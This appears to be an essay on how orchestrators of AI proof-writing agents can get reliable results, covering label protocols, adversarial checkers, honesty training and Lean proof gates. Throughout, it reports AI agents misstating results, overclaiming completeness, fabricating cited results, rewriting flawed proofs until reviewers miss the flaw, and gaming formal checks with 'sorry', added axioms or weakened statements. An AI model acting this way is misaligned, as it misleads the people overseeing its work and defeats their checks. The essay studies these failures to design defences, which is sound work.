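On July 18, 2026, Chao Xu, a computer scientist at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, published a protocol for running hundreds of subagents on open mathematical problems. It shares some ideas with OpenAI's prompt, including the registry and the treatment of blocked routes, but it properly accommodates partial and failed work. *What Mathematicians Teach Us About Balancing Openness and Rigor in AI Harnesses* describes the protocol's rules in detail.

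The agents keep their records in four files. One fixes the statement they are trying to prove. A registry lists every attempt, where it got stuck and which test would decide whether it is worth continuing. A third file holds blocked routes, including any that ended at a lemma as hard as the theorem, and a fourth holds results that other agents may build on. Each proof also carries a label, which depends on the checks it has passed and not on how confident its author is:

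| Label | What has happened | May other agents rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A subagent has written an apparently complete proof | No |
| Self-audited | The same subagent has checked it | No |
| Verifier-backed | Other agents have attacked it and rebuilt it from its main ideas | Not until it enters the file of proved results |
| Promoted | The system has entered it in that file | Yes |
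| Independently audited | A different family of models, or a human expert, has also checked it | Yes |

Under these rules, subagent A's lemma about primes would have entered the system as a candidate, and subagent B could not have used it. Even if A had rechecked its forty values and raised the label to "self-audited", B still could not have used the lemma. This seems a real improvement on asking agents to be careful, because the protocol doesn't rely on A being honest about how sure it is. The agents must still respect the labels, though. If a subagent can edit the file of proved results, only an instruction prevents it from promoting its own lemma, so it is safer to restrict access to the file.

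Xu reports that the agents solved three of ten open problems, working on each for at least ten hours unless they solved it sooner. The problems and logs are not public, and Xu did not compare these agents with others that had the same budget but no protocol. The labels may therefore have been very useful or made little difference.

### An orchestrator told to double-check

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on what happens when designers instruct the orchestrator. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One was whether changing a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. In each main run, an orchestrator based on Claude Opus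 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credit for experiments, and it could delegate work to subagents. Reviewers who had written the original papers rejected both results.

The researchers found that subagents hallucinated or misrepresented results five times. They had told the orchestrator to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught all five cases, so none reached the final draft.

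To look for such cases, Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the raw calls to the language model and all the code that the agents had committed. They spent over a hundred hours on the logs, according to their essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, but they could still have missed a sixth misreport. They didn't plant false reports to see how many the orchestrator would miss, and they give no estimate of how many they missed themselves. They acknowledge that reading logs involves discretion and that they may have found the failures they expected more readily than others. Their search was also more likely to find misreports that the orchestrator caught, because those leave a correction in the log, while a misreport that the orchestrator believes looks like any other result.

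Five cases would be too few even without that bias. An orchestrator with only a 55% chance of catching each misreport would still catch all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). There was also no run without the instruction to double-check, so the orchestrator might have caught some of the five anyway.

The agents followed other instructions in the same runs less well. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The researchers gave each agent a paid credit for the best AI reviewing tool available, and only one of the two used it. The agents acknowledged rules early on and ignored them later, which the researchers attribute partly to instructions getting lost when the software compresses a long context. An instruction to double-check could be lost the same way, so repeating it each time a subagent's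 report arrives would be safer than relying on a message from the first day.

The final papers were honest in most respects. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when experiments failed, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tabular models, called its honesty commendable but objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Subagent A made the same mistake with its forty primes, but here the overclaim was in the orchestrator's own paper. The agent's AI reviewer had already pointed out that six hand-designed statistics could not establish the conclusion.

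Adding caveats did not solve the problem. When reviewers criticised the basic design of the research, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added qualifications. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, found the prose so hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. The AI reviews listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. An orchestrator that asks for every caveat could end up with the same kind of report, so it would do better to ask which caveat would invalidate the result if true.

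### Training agents to admit failure

If a model learned in training to make its work look successful, an instruction to be honest has to overcome that habit. OpenAI tried to change the habit itself after o3 made false claims about its own actions. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training on infeasible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Any claim of success on an infeasible task must be false, so the grader doesn't have to examine the work.

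The GPT-5.6 models, which had a 93.6% misleading rate on incomplete OverclaimBench reviews, came out after that change. In 219 such reviews, they falsely claimed completeness 106 times (48.4%), didn't mention the gap 99 times (45.2%), and admitted it only 14 times. The three Claude models made explicit false claims more often, in 65.1% of 189 incomplete reviews, but they also admitted gaps more often, in 27.0%. One would expect roughly this pattern if OpenAI's training had discouraged false statements without teaching models to volunteer what they had left out. That is only a guess, though, because models from different companies differ in many other ways.

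The benchmark does not show whether the training had an effect, because nobody has tested a GPT-5.6 model without it and o3 was not included. The training also used infeasible tasks, where the honest report is "I couldn't do this". Every OverclaimBench task was feasible, so the honest report was "I didn't do all of this", which is more awkward to admit. A model could learn to make the first admission without learning to make the second.

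Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction will be enough, because models are under pressure to appear finished throughout the later stages of training. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied models that learned to cheat in coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Standard safety training removed the misalignment in tests that resembled ordinary chat, but not in tests where the model acted as an agent. If honesty training generalises in the same way, a model might be honest in conversation and still overclaim as a subagent.

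They therefore want developers to measure the accuracy of reports separately from the quality of the work. Otherwise a model could seem more honest only because it finished more of its reviews, as happened with delegation.

Another approach is to train the model to write a second report, leaving the main one unchanged. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a "confession", an account of how far it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and its contents did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model could admit misbehaviour without losing reward. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved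 well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must have been higher. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from asking a separate question.

An orchestrator could adopt the idea without any training by asking each subagent, after its report, which parts of the assignment it had not completed and which claims it had not tested. The answers would be short enough to read in full. They should be most useful for skipped files and failed tools, because the subagent's context contains evidence of those gaps. A subagent would not report a subtle mistake in its proof if it believed the proof was correct.

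## The case for adversarial checking

An agent that didn't write a proof may notice a mistake that the author missed, especially if finding mistakes is its only task. In adversarial checking, the orchestrator has the proof judged by a checker, an AI agent that judges another agent's work, rather than asking the author whether it is right. The orchestrator tells the checker to try to show that the proof is wrong.

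A checker has an easier job than the subagent that wrote the proof, because one false step is enough to invalidate a proof and an objection is often simple to confirm. For example, n = 40 alone refutes subagent A's lemma about primes. Checkers can read ordinary mathematical prose, so they can work in fields where nobody has written the definitions in a formal language. They can also keep up with the subagents, which human referees can't. An AI system can write a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, as Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues point out in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), but an expert may need days to check it.

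### Separating the checker from the author

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent with three subagents. A Generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical language, a Verifier examines it, and a Reviser repairs it. The cycle repeats until the Verifier, which alone decides whether a solution passes, approves one. If the attempts reach a preset limit without approval, Aletheia reports that it has failed.

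Feng and colleagues built the loop this way because they had noticed that a model can recognise flaws it missed while writing if it looks at its final output apart from the reasoning that produced it. They suggest that training may reward the model for guessing or bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may lend misleading support to a wrong answer. In either case, the remedy is to have the checker start from the finished proof.

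Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 Olympiad-level problems, and human experts graded those solutions at 98.3%. It returned solutions to fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and a little over 82% of those solutions were correct. The Verifier had approved the wrong solutions, nearly a fifth of those returned, and they are a bigger problem than the unanswered exercises, which an orchestrator can assign to someone else.

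The Verifier's approval was much less reliable when Aletheia tried 700 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. *QED* (An, Ye et al., 2026) reports that Aletheia flagged 212 solutions as potentially correct and that experts confirmed only 13 (6%) as meaningfully valid. This could happen without the Verifier becoming less accurate. Suppose a checker passes 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. If half the proofs it receives are correct, about 95% of the proofs it accepts will be correct. If only 2% are correct, which is quite possible for famous open problems, that share falls to about 27%. Aletheia did better on First Proof, a set of ten research problems, where a majority of assessors accepted six of its solutions, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

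The loop doesn't depend on a particular model. Huang and Yang used a similar design with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. Feng and colleagues credit that design with raising each model to gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The verifier in QED, an open-source system, is given only the original problem and the proof document, because An and colleagues found that a model that has just written a proof tends to accept its own argument. They also split the checking into two stages, since a checker that looks for every kind of fault at once tends to miss serious ones.

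In the first stage, the verifier compares the statement the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word. Any added assumption or weakened conclusion is an automatic failure. This check targets the problem seen in the Rocq experiments, where agents "proved" theorems by changing what they meant. The verifier then looks up every cited theorem at its source, confirms that the wording matches and checks that the theorem's conditions hold. It also checks that the proof's outline has no unresolved subgoals. Only proofs that pass all these checks go on to the second stage, where the verifier takes each assertion in turn, quotes its justification and marks it as a pass, a fail or uncertain.

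The prover must tag every difficult original step and write it out in full, without words such as "clearly" or "obviously". According to the software's documentation, *QED* by An and Ye, the verifier independently identifies the difficult steps and flags any that the prover left untagged. The prover can therefore no longer hide the hard part of a proof by calling it routine, unless the verifier also classifies it as routine.

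QED can run up to three verifiers on each proof, based on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A "verdict" agent reads their reports and accepts the proof only if every verifier has passed it. After a rejection, the prover receives its old proof and the reports and tries again, for up to nine rounds by default. For harder problems, a "regulator" agent decides whether to repair the proof, revise the plan behind it or start over. An and colleagues added the regulator because models tend to drop a sound plan as soon as they reach a difficult step.

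In an evaluation of QED published in April 2026, mathematicians supplied five open problems. QED solved three, and the mathematicians confirmed the proofs. One mathematician had expected that a certain kind of fluid flow could mix a substance exponentially fast, but QED proved that it can't. On another of the three, QED's verifier found structural errors in the first two attempts and passed the third. On the remaining two problems, the verifier rejected the proof in all nine rounds, so an orchestrator relying on QED would have correctly learned that QED had no proof of either.

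Five problems are a small sample, and An and colleagues didn't test QED with parts of the checking switched off, because experts would have had to review many more proofs. They also don't report any expert review of the attempts the verifier rejected, so we can't tell whether any were correct. The mathematician who supplied the two unsolved problems described one as a standard exercise for graduate students that requires adapting the method of a particular paper, and strict checking can't help if the prover doesn't try that method.

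The third solved problem, constructing a function that satisfies a list of conditions, showed a different limit. QED's first solution passed every check, but the experts saw that it was a degenerate case and that they had made the conditions too weak. QED's word-by-word comparison couldn't have caught this, because the fault was in the original problem statement. After the experts strengthened the conditions, QED found a suitable function.

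An and colleagues recommend mixing model families so that the checker doesn't share the prover's blind spots. On four of the problems, GPT-5.4 wrote the proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked them and Claude gave the verdict. On the fifth, Claude Opus 4.6 filled all three roles. Both arrangements produced correct proofs, so the results don't show whether mixing helped. In *STAR-P’olyaMath*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that mixing models consistently weakened their system on competition mathematics. But they measured how well the whole system solved problems, and a mixed system could solve fewer problems while accepting fewer false proofs.

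### What counts as a pass

A checker may find no error in a proof without finding a reason to believe it. For example, testing subagent A's lemma at n = 5, 12 and 30 gives a prime each time, so the lemma passes under a rule of "accept unless refuted".

*When Wrong Answers Look Right* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a debate system that requires positive evidence. *VeRA* (2026), which reports the same figures, describes the procedure in more detail. Five GPT-5.2 agents with different instructions examine a proposed answer to a competition problem. One checks the algebra, one checks whether the theorems apply, one solves the problem independently, one looks at boundary cases and one cross-checks by calculation.

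Each agent restates the claim, lists ways it could fail, runs its own check and considers the strongest opposing argument. It then must decide whether the evidence supports the answer, the evidence refutes it, or the reasoning is insufficient. In later rounds, the agents see the vote count, the unresolved disagreements and messages from one another. Each must respond to an opposing claim and run a new concrete check. The debate lasts up to five rounds, though a unanimous vote can end it after two.

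The system accepts an answer only if at least three of the five agents explicitly find it supported. An undecided agent counts against acceptance, so there can't be a tie, and an answer with two votes in favour, none against and three of "insufficient" would be rejected. The system doesn't revise rejected answers, because it is meant to filter collections of problems and has no prover to send the answers back to.

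The researchers tested it on 195 answers to 58 problems. Each problem had one correct answer and two or three wrong ones. The baseline was a single GPT-5.2 judge, and the table shows averages over three runs.

| | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (of 137) | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 58) | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Precision (share of accepted answers that are correct) | 55.1% | 92.5% |
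| Problems with every answer classified correctly | 33.3% | 59.8% |

The single judge's precision of 55.1% was better than the 29.7% that accepting everything would have given, but an orchestrator that relied on it would have built on a wrong answer almost half the time. With debate, that happens about once in thirteen acceptances. Debate still classified only about 35 of the 58 problems completely, and it rejected the correct answer in 21 of the other 23.

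Debate also used up to 25 model calls per answer, compared with one for the single judge, so some of the improvement comes from the extra calls. After accounting for repeated checking, Sun and colleagues found that most of the remaining drop in false acceptances came from the positive-evidence rule and the different roles. However, the agents judged answers, which an agent can test by solving the problem again. Solving it again is less useful for checking a long proof, because the argument may be wrong even if the conclusion is true.

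*VeRA* doesn't report how thorough the agents' checks were, and requiring positive evidence helps only if the evidence is good. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives an example of weak evidence from outside mathematics. The task was to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. In at least 89% of the cases where the judge wrongly accepted a rule, it had run the rule on the examples the proposer had already worked through and hadn't tested it on the new grid. A checker like that would accept Subagent A's forty primes. It would be safer to require the checker to test something the author's report doesn't mention.

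A checker can also silently correct a flawed step and then certify the result, as some models did in Smyth and colleagues' tests. QED requires the verifier to quote each justification, which should make such a substitution easier to spot.

Other designers base acceptance on open objections instead of votes. In Zhao, Yuan and colleagues' *RMA*, a system for developing research proofs, a critic records every gap it finds and grades it by its effect on the result. The system can't declare a problem solved while any gap that would invalidate the conclusion is open, or while a separate judge finds the proof incomplete. Poor notation doesn't block acceptance. This seems a sensible way to avoid rejecting good proofs over trifles, but it depends on accurate grading. If the critic files a missing lemma under "presentation", that gap won't block acceptance.

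RMA also checks whether the proof adopted the intended reading of the problem or one that makes it trivial. The other checks don't test this, so a correct proof of the wrong problem could pass all of them. After the prover patches a gap, the critic rereads the whole proof in the next round rather than relying on the prover's claim that the gap is closed, and records any remaining defect as a new issue.

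### A proof that arrived with its flaw marked

In the AI co-mathematician, which Google DeepMind built to help mathematicians with their research, reviewer agents check every report before it counts as finished. A project coordinator discusses the problem with the user and divides it into "workstreams", each with its own coordinator and subagents. At the end, the workstream coordinator must submit a written report to several reviewer agents, which have tools to check the report's logic, references and code output.

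All the reviewers must approve. The same reviewers stay on in every round, so they can see whether a revision answers their earlier objections. If the coordinator can't satisfy them, it can escalate to the project coordinator. The system then marks the workstream as unfinished and shows the user a warning alongside the report. Zheng and colleagues enforce the approval rule in software, so a coordinator can't mark its own work as complete by ignoring an instruction.

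Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, used the system on a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of unsolved problems in group theory. The question was whether every finite group has a "just finite" presentation. A presentation describes a group by listing generators and the equations, called relations, that they must satisfy. It is just finite if the group is finite but removing any one relation makes the group infinite.

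The system started one workstream to prove the statement and another to disprove it. A coordinator had a program search for presentations that aren't just finite, and it found two. The coordinator recognised that this didn't refute the statement, because one group can have many presentations, and it sent a report with a sharper conjecture for review. A reviewer then spotted a method that might prove the original statement. The coordinator switched to writing up that proof, but a reviewer found a flaw in it that the system couldn't fix. Lackenby received the proof marked as incorrect, with the reviewer's criticism.

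The idea was to start from a presentation with no redundant relations. For each relation r = 1, we introduce a new generator b and replace the relation with two others:

r⁻¹br = b² and b⁻¹rb = r².

Together these force b and r to equal 1, so the group doesn't change. We still need to show that dropping either relation makes the group infinite. Without the first, b has infinite order. Without the second, the group is two groups joined along the powers of r, which is infinite as long as each contains something other than those powers.

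The system could not handle the case where one of them contained nothing else, which was a real gap. Suppose we describe the trivial group by one generator x with x² = 1 and x³ = 1. If we apply the construction and then drop the second new relation for r = x³, this leaves a group of six elements, not an infinite group.

Lackenby saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy", and when he read the reviewer's objection, he realised he knew how to fill the gap. *Every finite group admits a just finite presentation* (Lackenby, 2026) shows that the bad case can arise only when the original group is cyclic, meaning a single element generates it, and gives cyclic groups a separate presentation with two relations. The AI co-mathematician confirmed the fix and wrote up the proof. Lackenby then generalised the theorem and sent the paper back for a last review, which found two minor issues.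 The human referee later extended the result to more classes of groups.

The review was useful even though it ended in rejection. Lackenby would have had to find the flaw without help if the system had reported the proof as complete, and he would never have seen the strategy if it had reported only failure. But the warning was valuable mainly because he could act on it, and he thinks the system works best when the user knows the area. Zheng and colleagues also say that some other early users found the system less effective.

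The system also did well on a test whose results are harder to cherry-pick. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran it on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, without letting the developers see the questions. It solved 23 of 48 (48%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, solved 19%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the enforced reviews, the parallel workstreams and the tools. But the system had no limit on computing, unlike the models usually tested on FrontierMath, so the reviews may account for only a small part of the improvement.

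### Rejected proofs and endless revisions

The debate system rejected 21 of 58 correct answers, or 36%. According to *VeRA*, some had solutions that were hard to check, some drew incorrect objections, and others had mixed evidence and fell short of three votes. These rejections hardly matter to someone collecting reliable problems, because there are plenty more. They matter much more in research, where a team may produce only one correct proof of an open problem in thousands of attempts. That proof is also likely to be long and unfamiliar, and therefore hard to confirm.

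A checker that has to find a fault can also invent one. In the study of weak judges, wrongful acceptances came from too little checking and wrongful rejections from the wrong kind of checking, so telling a checker to be stricter may not reduce wrongful rejections. The orchestrator could ask the checker for a counterexample or the exact step that fails, and have another agent test the objection before discarding the proof. It should also keep rejected proofs with the objections to them, as the AI co-mathematician did for Lackenby.

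Repeated revision can also get a false proof accepted. Zheng and colleagues found that a prover that can't repair a flawed argument sometimes keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer see the flaw. They call this "reviewer-pleasing bias" and say it is relatively rare. The resulting proof is worse than the first draft because the error is harder for people to spot too. This can happen without any intent by the prover, since a loop that stops at the first approval gives a false proof another chance to pass with each draft. If a checker wrongly passes 5% of false proofs, nine independent attempts would give a 37% chance of at least one false acceptance (1 − 0.95⁹). Successive drafts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but a proof that passes in round nine deserves more suspicion than one that passes in round one.

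One precaution is to give the final draft to a checker that hasn't seen the earlier drafts. Anthropic's *Math Olympiad*, a plugin for competition problems, uses verifiers with fresh contexts to attack each proof and abstains when it can't produce a sound one. A fresh checker may raise objections that an earlier reviewer had already settled, so this takes more time and probably loses some correct proofs.

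In other cases, the prover and the reviewers never agree. The AI co-mathematician's agents sometimes revise and reject in a cycle while the reasoning becomes increasingly hallucinated. Users call this a "death spiral", and experienced users have learned to recognise it and trust the output less. An orchestrator needs a fixed limit, such as Aletheia's cap on attempts or QED's nine rounds, and a way to report that the work stopped because it reached that limit.

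Adversarial checking takes a modest amount of computation by research standards. *Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations* (2026), a paper on how substances spread in moving fluids, contains proofs that QED produced in less than 36 hours without field-specific instructions. Twenty-five calls to check one important lemma would be worthwhile if a hundred later results depended on it. In a run with thousands of agents, checking every message that way would be wasteful, so the orchestrator would do better to save the full procedure for claims that other subagents are about to use.

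## The case for accepting only machine-checked proofs

Every checker in the previous section was a language model reading prose, so a false proof could get past it if it were polished enough. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq accept a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. An orchestrator could therefore ignore what its subagents write about their proofs and accept a lemma only when it comes with a formal proof that the proof assistant has checked.

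Under this rule, the orchestrator doesn't need honest subagents to get correct theorems. Once it has fixed the formal statement, a subagent's report of "proved", "nearly proved" or "routine" has no effect on whether the proof is accepted. Subagent A could not have added Lemma 1 to the shared record on the basis of forty prime values, because a Lean proof must cover every n, and a false lemma has no such proof. Miranda (2026), in *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research*, argues that people who work with agents should ask which process makes a model's mistakes easy to detect, rather than which model is best. For proofs, it is hard to think of an easier process than running a proof checker.

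The rule does assume that the formal statement means the same as the informal one, which the software cannot check.

### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that a person or machine has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and basic rules of logic. Hardly anyone writes proofs in that much detail. In Lean, a person or an agent writes commands called tactics, such as "simplify this expression" or "use induction", and each one may stand for hundreds of logical steps. Lean expands these commands into a complete proof in its core logic. A program called the kernel then accepts or rejects that proof.

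The core logic treats every statement as a type and every proof as an object of that type. In programming, a type is a kind of data, such as a number or a piece of text, and many languages won't run a program that passes text to a function that takes a number. The kernel checks proofs the same way. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so if an agent applies that function to a proof of a different statement R, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the whole argument. The kernel doesn't assess whether the argument is plausible or well written.

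The kernel can be small because it only checks proofs. Tactics, search programs and language models find them, and nobody has to trust these tools because the kernel rejects any bad proofs they produce. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes the kernel as the smallest and most trusted part of Lean. Checking is also fast. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of Lean's newer kernels checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

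Even a small program can have bugs. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes a "refutation" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and also got past an independent checker. Paulson thinks Lean's design puts too much into the kernel. Lean's developers responded by shipping four extra kernels, so that a false proof would have to get past several programs. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it is consistent, assuming that set theory is. Its creator, Breitner, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. For now, gaps in agents' proofs are a bigger risk to an orchestrator because they are easier to produce, but they are also easy to detect.

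### A tiny theorem, proved and not proved

Consider the statement that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. Lean defines addition by two rules: m + 0 = m, and m + (k + 1) = (m + k) + 1. The first rule immediately gives n + 0 = n, but 0 + n = n takes a short induction:

```lean
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0     => rfl
  | k + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_plus k)
```

The second line covers n = 0. 0 + 0 is 0 by the first rule, so `rfl` proves that the two sides are equal by definition. The third line covers n = k + 1. It takes the theorem for k, which is 0 + k = k, and adds 1 to both sides to get (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1. The left side is 0 + (k + 1) by the second rule, so this is the equation we need. Lean also checks that the theorem refers to itself only for a smaller number, so the argument isn't circular.

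An agent that couldn't find this proof might write:

```lean
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n := sorry
```

The word "sorry" is a placeholder that lets people compile a file before they have finished it. Lean prints a warning but lets later theorems use the result. The agent could also assume what it was supposed to prove:

```lean
axiom trust_me : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n := trust_me
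```

This version compiles without even a warning, because the theorem does follow from the axiom.

The orchestrator can tell the three versions apart by running `#print axioms zero_plus`, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems.

| Version | Axioms listed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | none | accept |
| Placeholder | `sorryAx` | reject |
| Added axiom | `trust_me` | reject |

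`sorryAx` is the axiom behind `sorry`, and according to the Lean manual it "can be used to prove anything". Most mathematics relies on three standard axioms, so requiring an empty axiom list would be too strict. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty type, and `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal. The orchestrator should reject any proof that depends on other axioms. This check is easy to automate. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) does so with an "axiom gate", which also bars proofs that hand a calculation to compiled code, because that method is much faster but requires trusting the compiler.

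The axiom list is especially useful for a team because it covers a theorem's dependencies. Suppose subagent A had closed Lemma 1 with `sorry` and subagent B had used the lemma to prove the theorem about even numbers. B's own proof would contain no placeholder, and Lean's editor would show the usual check marks beside it. But the axiom list for B's theorem would include `sorryAx`, and so would the list for anything subagent C deduced from that theorem. The orchestrator could learn that part of the proof was missing by checking only the last theorem, without reading A's report.

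An agent could still cheat in ways that the axiom list doesn't show, for example by changing a definition so that the theorem looks the same but becomes trivial. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. The orchestrator or a person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and the subagent submits its proof in a separate file. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox and checks that the statement and all the definitions it depends on match the trusted file. It then checks the axioms and passes the proof to the kernel. The subagent must not be able to edit the trusted file or the checker.

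### The gate in a multi-agent run

The stricter tool that Baudart and colleagues built for Rocq works similarly. It seals each proof inside a module and then tries to derive the original theorem from the result. If a subagent has redefined a type inside the module, the derivation fails. The tool also rejects any axiom that isn't on an approved list.

In the Putnam run, the 141 subagents and their orchestrator compiled code about 3,100 times, and about half of the attempts produced errors, which the agents then fixed. Once the orchestrator had an overall structure for a proof, it sent lemma provers to work on the parts, bug fixers to repair code that didn't compile, and another 13 subagents to fill in unfinished skeletons. The 15 verifiers looked for axioms and leftover "Admitted" stubs, Rocq's equivalent of "sorry". All ten finished proofs passed the stricter tool with only standard axioms,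 and five used no axioms. However, one of the ten had at first exploited a loophole in the formal statement.

The two failures better illustrate what the gate does. The agents had written 2,294 and 1,160 lines of Rocq for those problems, but the gate accepted neither proof, so the score stayed at ten out of twelve. A team working in prose might well have reported the proofs as complete "up to technical details".

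However, the gate didn't prevent wasted work. The run cost an estimated $1,760, and about 800 million of its 1.9 billion tokens went to the two unsolved problems, partly because many subagents worked on the same obstacle without a new idea. The tool also initially rejected valid proofs of two problems because types defined inside the sealed module didn't match those outside.

In a much larger run in August 2026, Anthropic's agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's technical report gives a count of 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. Because Lean's kernel checks every step, the small error rates that undermine long informal proofs don't accumulate, so an agent can safely use thousands of results it has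 never read.

The agents still needed coordination. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) describes the platform they used, which splits a large theorem into small proof obligations and records the dependencies between them. Early attempts without it failed because agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated one another's work.

### The first large test on open problems

Fermat's Last Theorem already had a proof, but *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reports the first large test of whether agents could settle open problems under the same rule. Google DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Nexus, receives a Lean file with a "sorry" where the proof should be. It can edit only the marked parts of the file, and it succeeds only if it returns a proof with no "sorry".

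The researchers built a basic agent and a more elaborate one. In the basic agent, several subagents work independently. Each edits its proof, runs Lean, reads the error messages and tries again. When a session ends without a proof, the subagent leaves a comment for the next session on what it has learned. The elaborate agent adds a shared collection of unfinished proofs. Other models rank these by how promising they look, so that subagents can build on the best ones. Its subagents can also send a missing step to AlphaProof, a specialised prover that DeepMind trained on Olympiad-level problems.

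The elaborate agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and proved 9 (2.5%), for a few hundred dollars each, not counting the cost of the 344 failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026) point out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and that the proofs unambiguously resolved four of these. The agent also settled 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

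The researchers then gave the nine solved problems to the basic agent, and it solved all of them. The elaborate agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. This comparison favours the elaborate agent, since it leaves out any problem that only the basic agent could have solved. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit the basic agent's success to better language models and feedback from Lean's compiler.

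The researchers' review of the failures is the best evidence in this test for a strict gate. For a sample of unsolved problems, they read the unfinished proofs that the ranking models had scored highest. The agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, then closed that lemma with "sorry". It did this even when told not to. In other cases it had left a lemma unproved, claiming it was an established result in the literature, but the researchers found that the agent had made the result up. An orchestrator that trusted these reports would have believed that several problems were nearly solved, but under the "no sorry" rule none counted as solved.

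Requiring machine-checked proofs protects only the list of accepted results from overclaiming. An orchestrator still has to rely on the subagents' descriptions or another model's ranking to decide which unfinished approach deserves more effort.

### What formalising costs

A common objection is that formal proofs take too much work. Lean requires justification for steps that a mathematician would skip, and until recently formalising a major theorem could take a team years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had £1 million to formalise much of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem over five years. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard admits that Anthropic's agents finished first, in 11 days, but wonders whether they spent more money.

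For smaller problems, the cost is known and has become modest:

| Test (2026) | System | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 Erdős statements (May) | AlphaProof Nexus | 9 (2.5%) | a few hundred dollars per solution |
| 492 OEIS conjectures (May) | AlphaProof Nexus | 44 (9%) | roughly $10 per solution |
| The same 492 (August) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 (30%) | about $10 per solution |
| Random 100 of the 492 (August) | Claude Fable 5 | 44 (44%) | at most $200 per attempt |
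| 68 hard Erdős problems (September) | GPT-6 Astra | 3% | at most $300 per attempt |

The August results come from *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), which gave general-purpose models a command line, a text editor and a budget tracker. This simple setup solved more than three times as many conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus, though with newer models. Giving the models subagents or a library of 476,000 papers made no difference. Most of the OEIS conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians, which helps explain why the same approach did so poorly on the 68 Erdős problems Bloom had chosen for their difficulty and interest.

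Formalising a proof that already exists in prose is easier still. The agents in *LeanMarathon* (2026) translated two research papers on Erdős problems into Lean, proving 258 lemmas and theorems with no "sorry" placeholders. By November, Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) offered instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model could use to verify their own papers.

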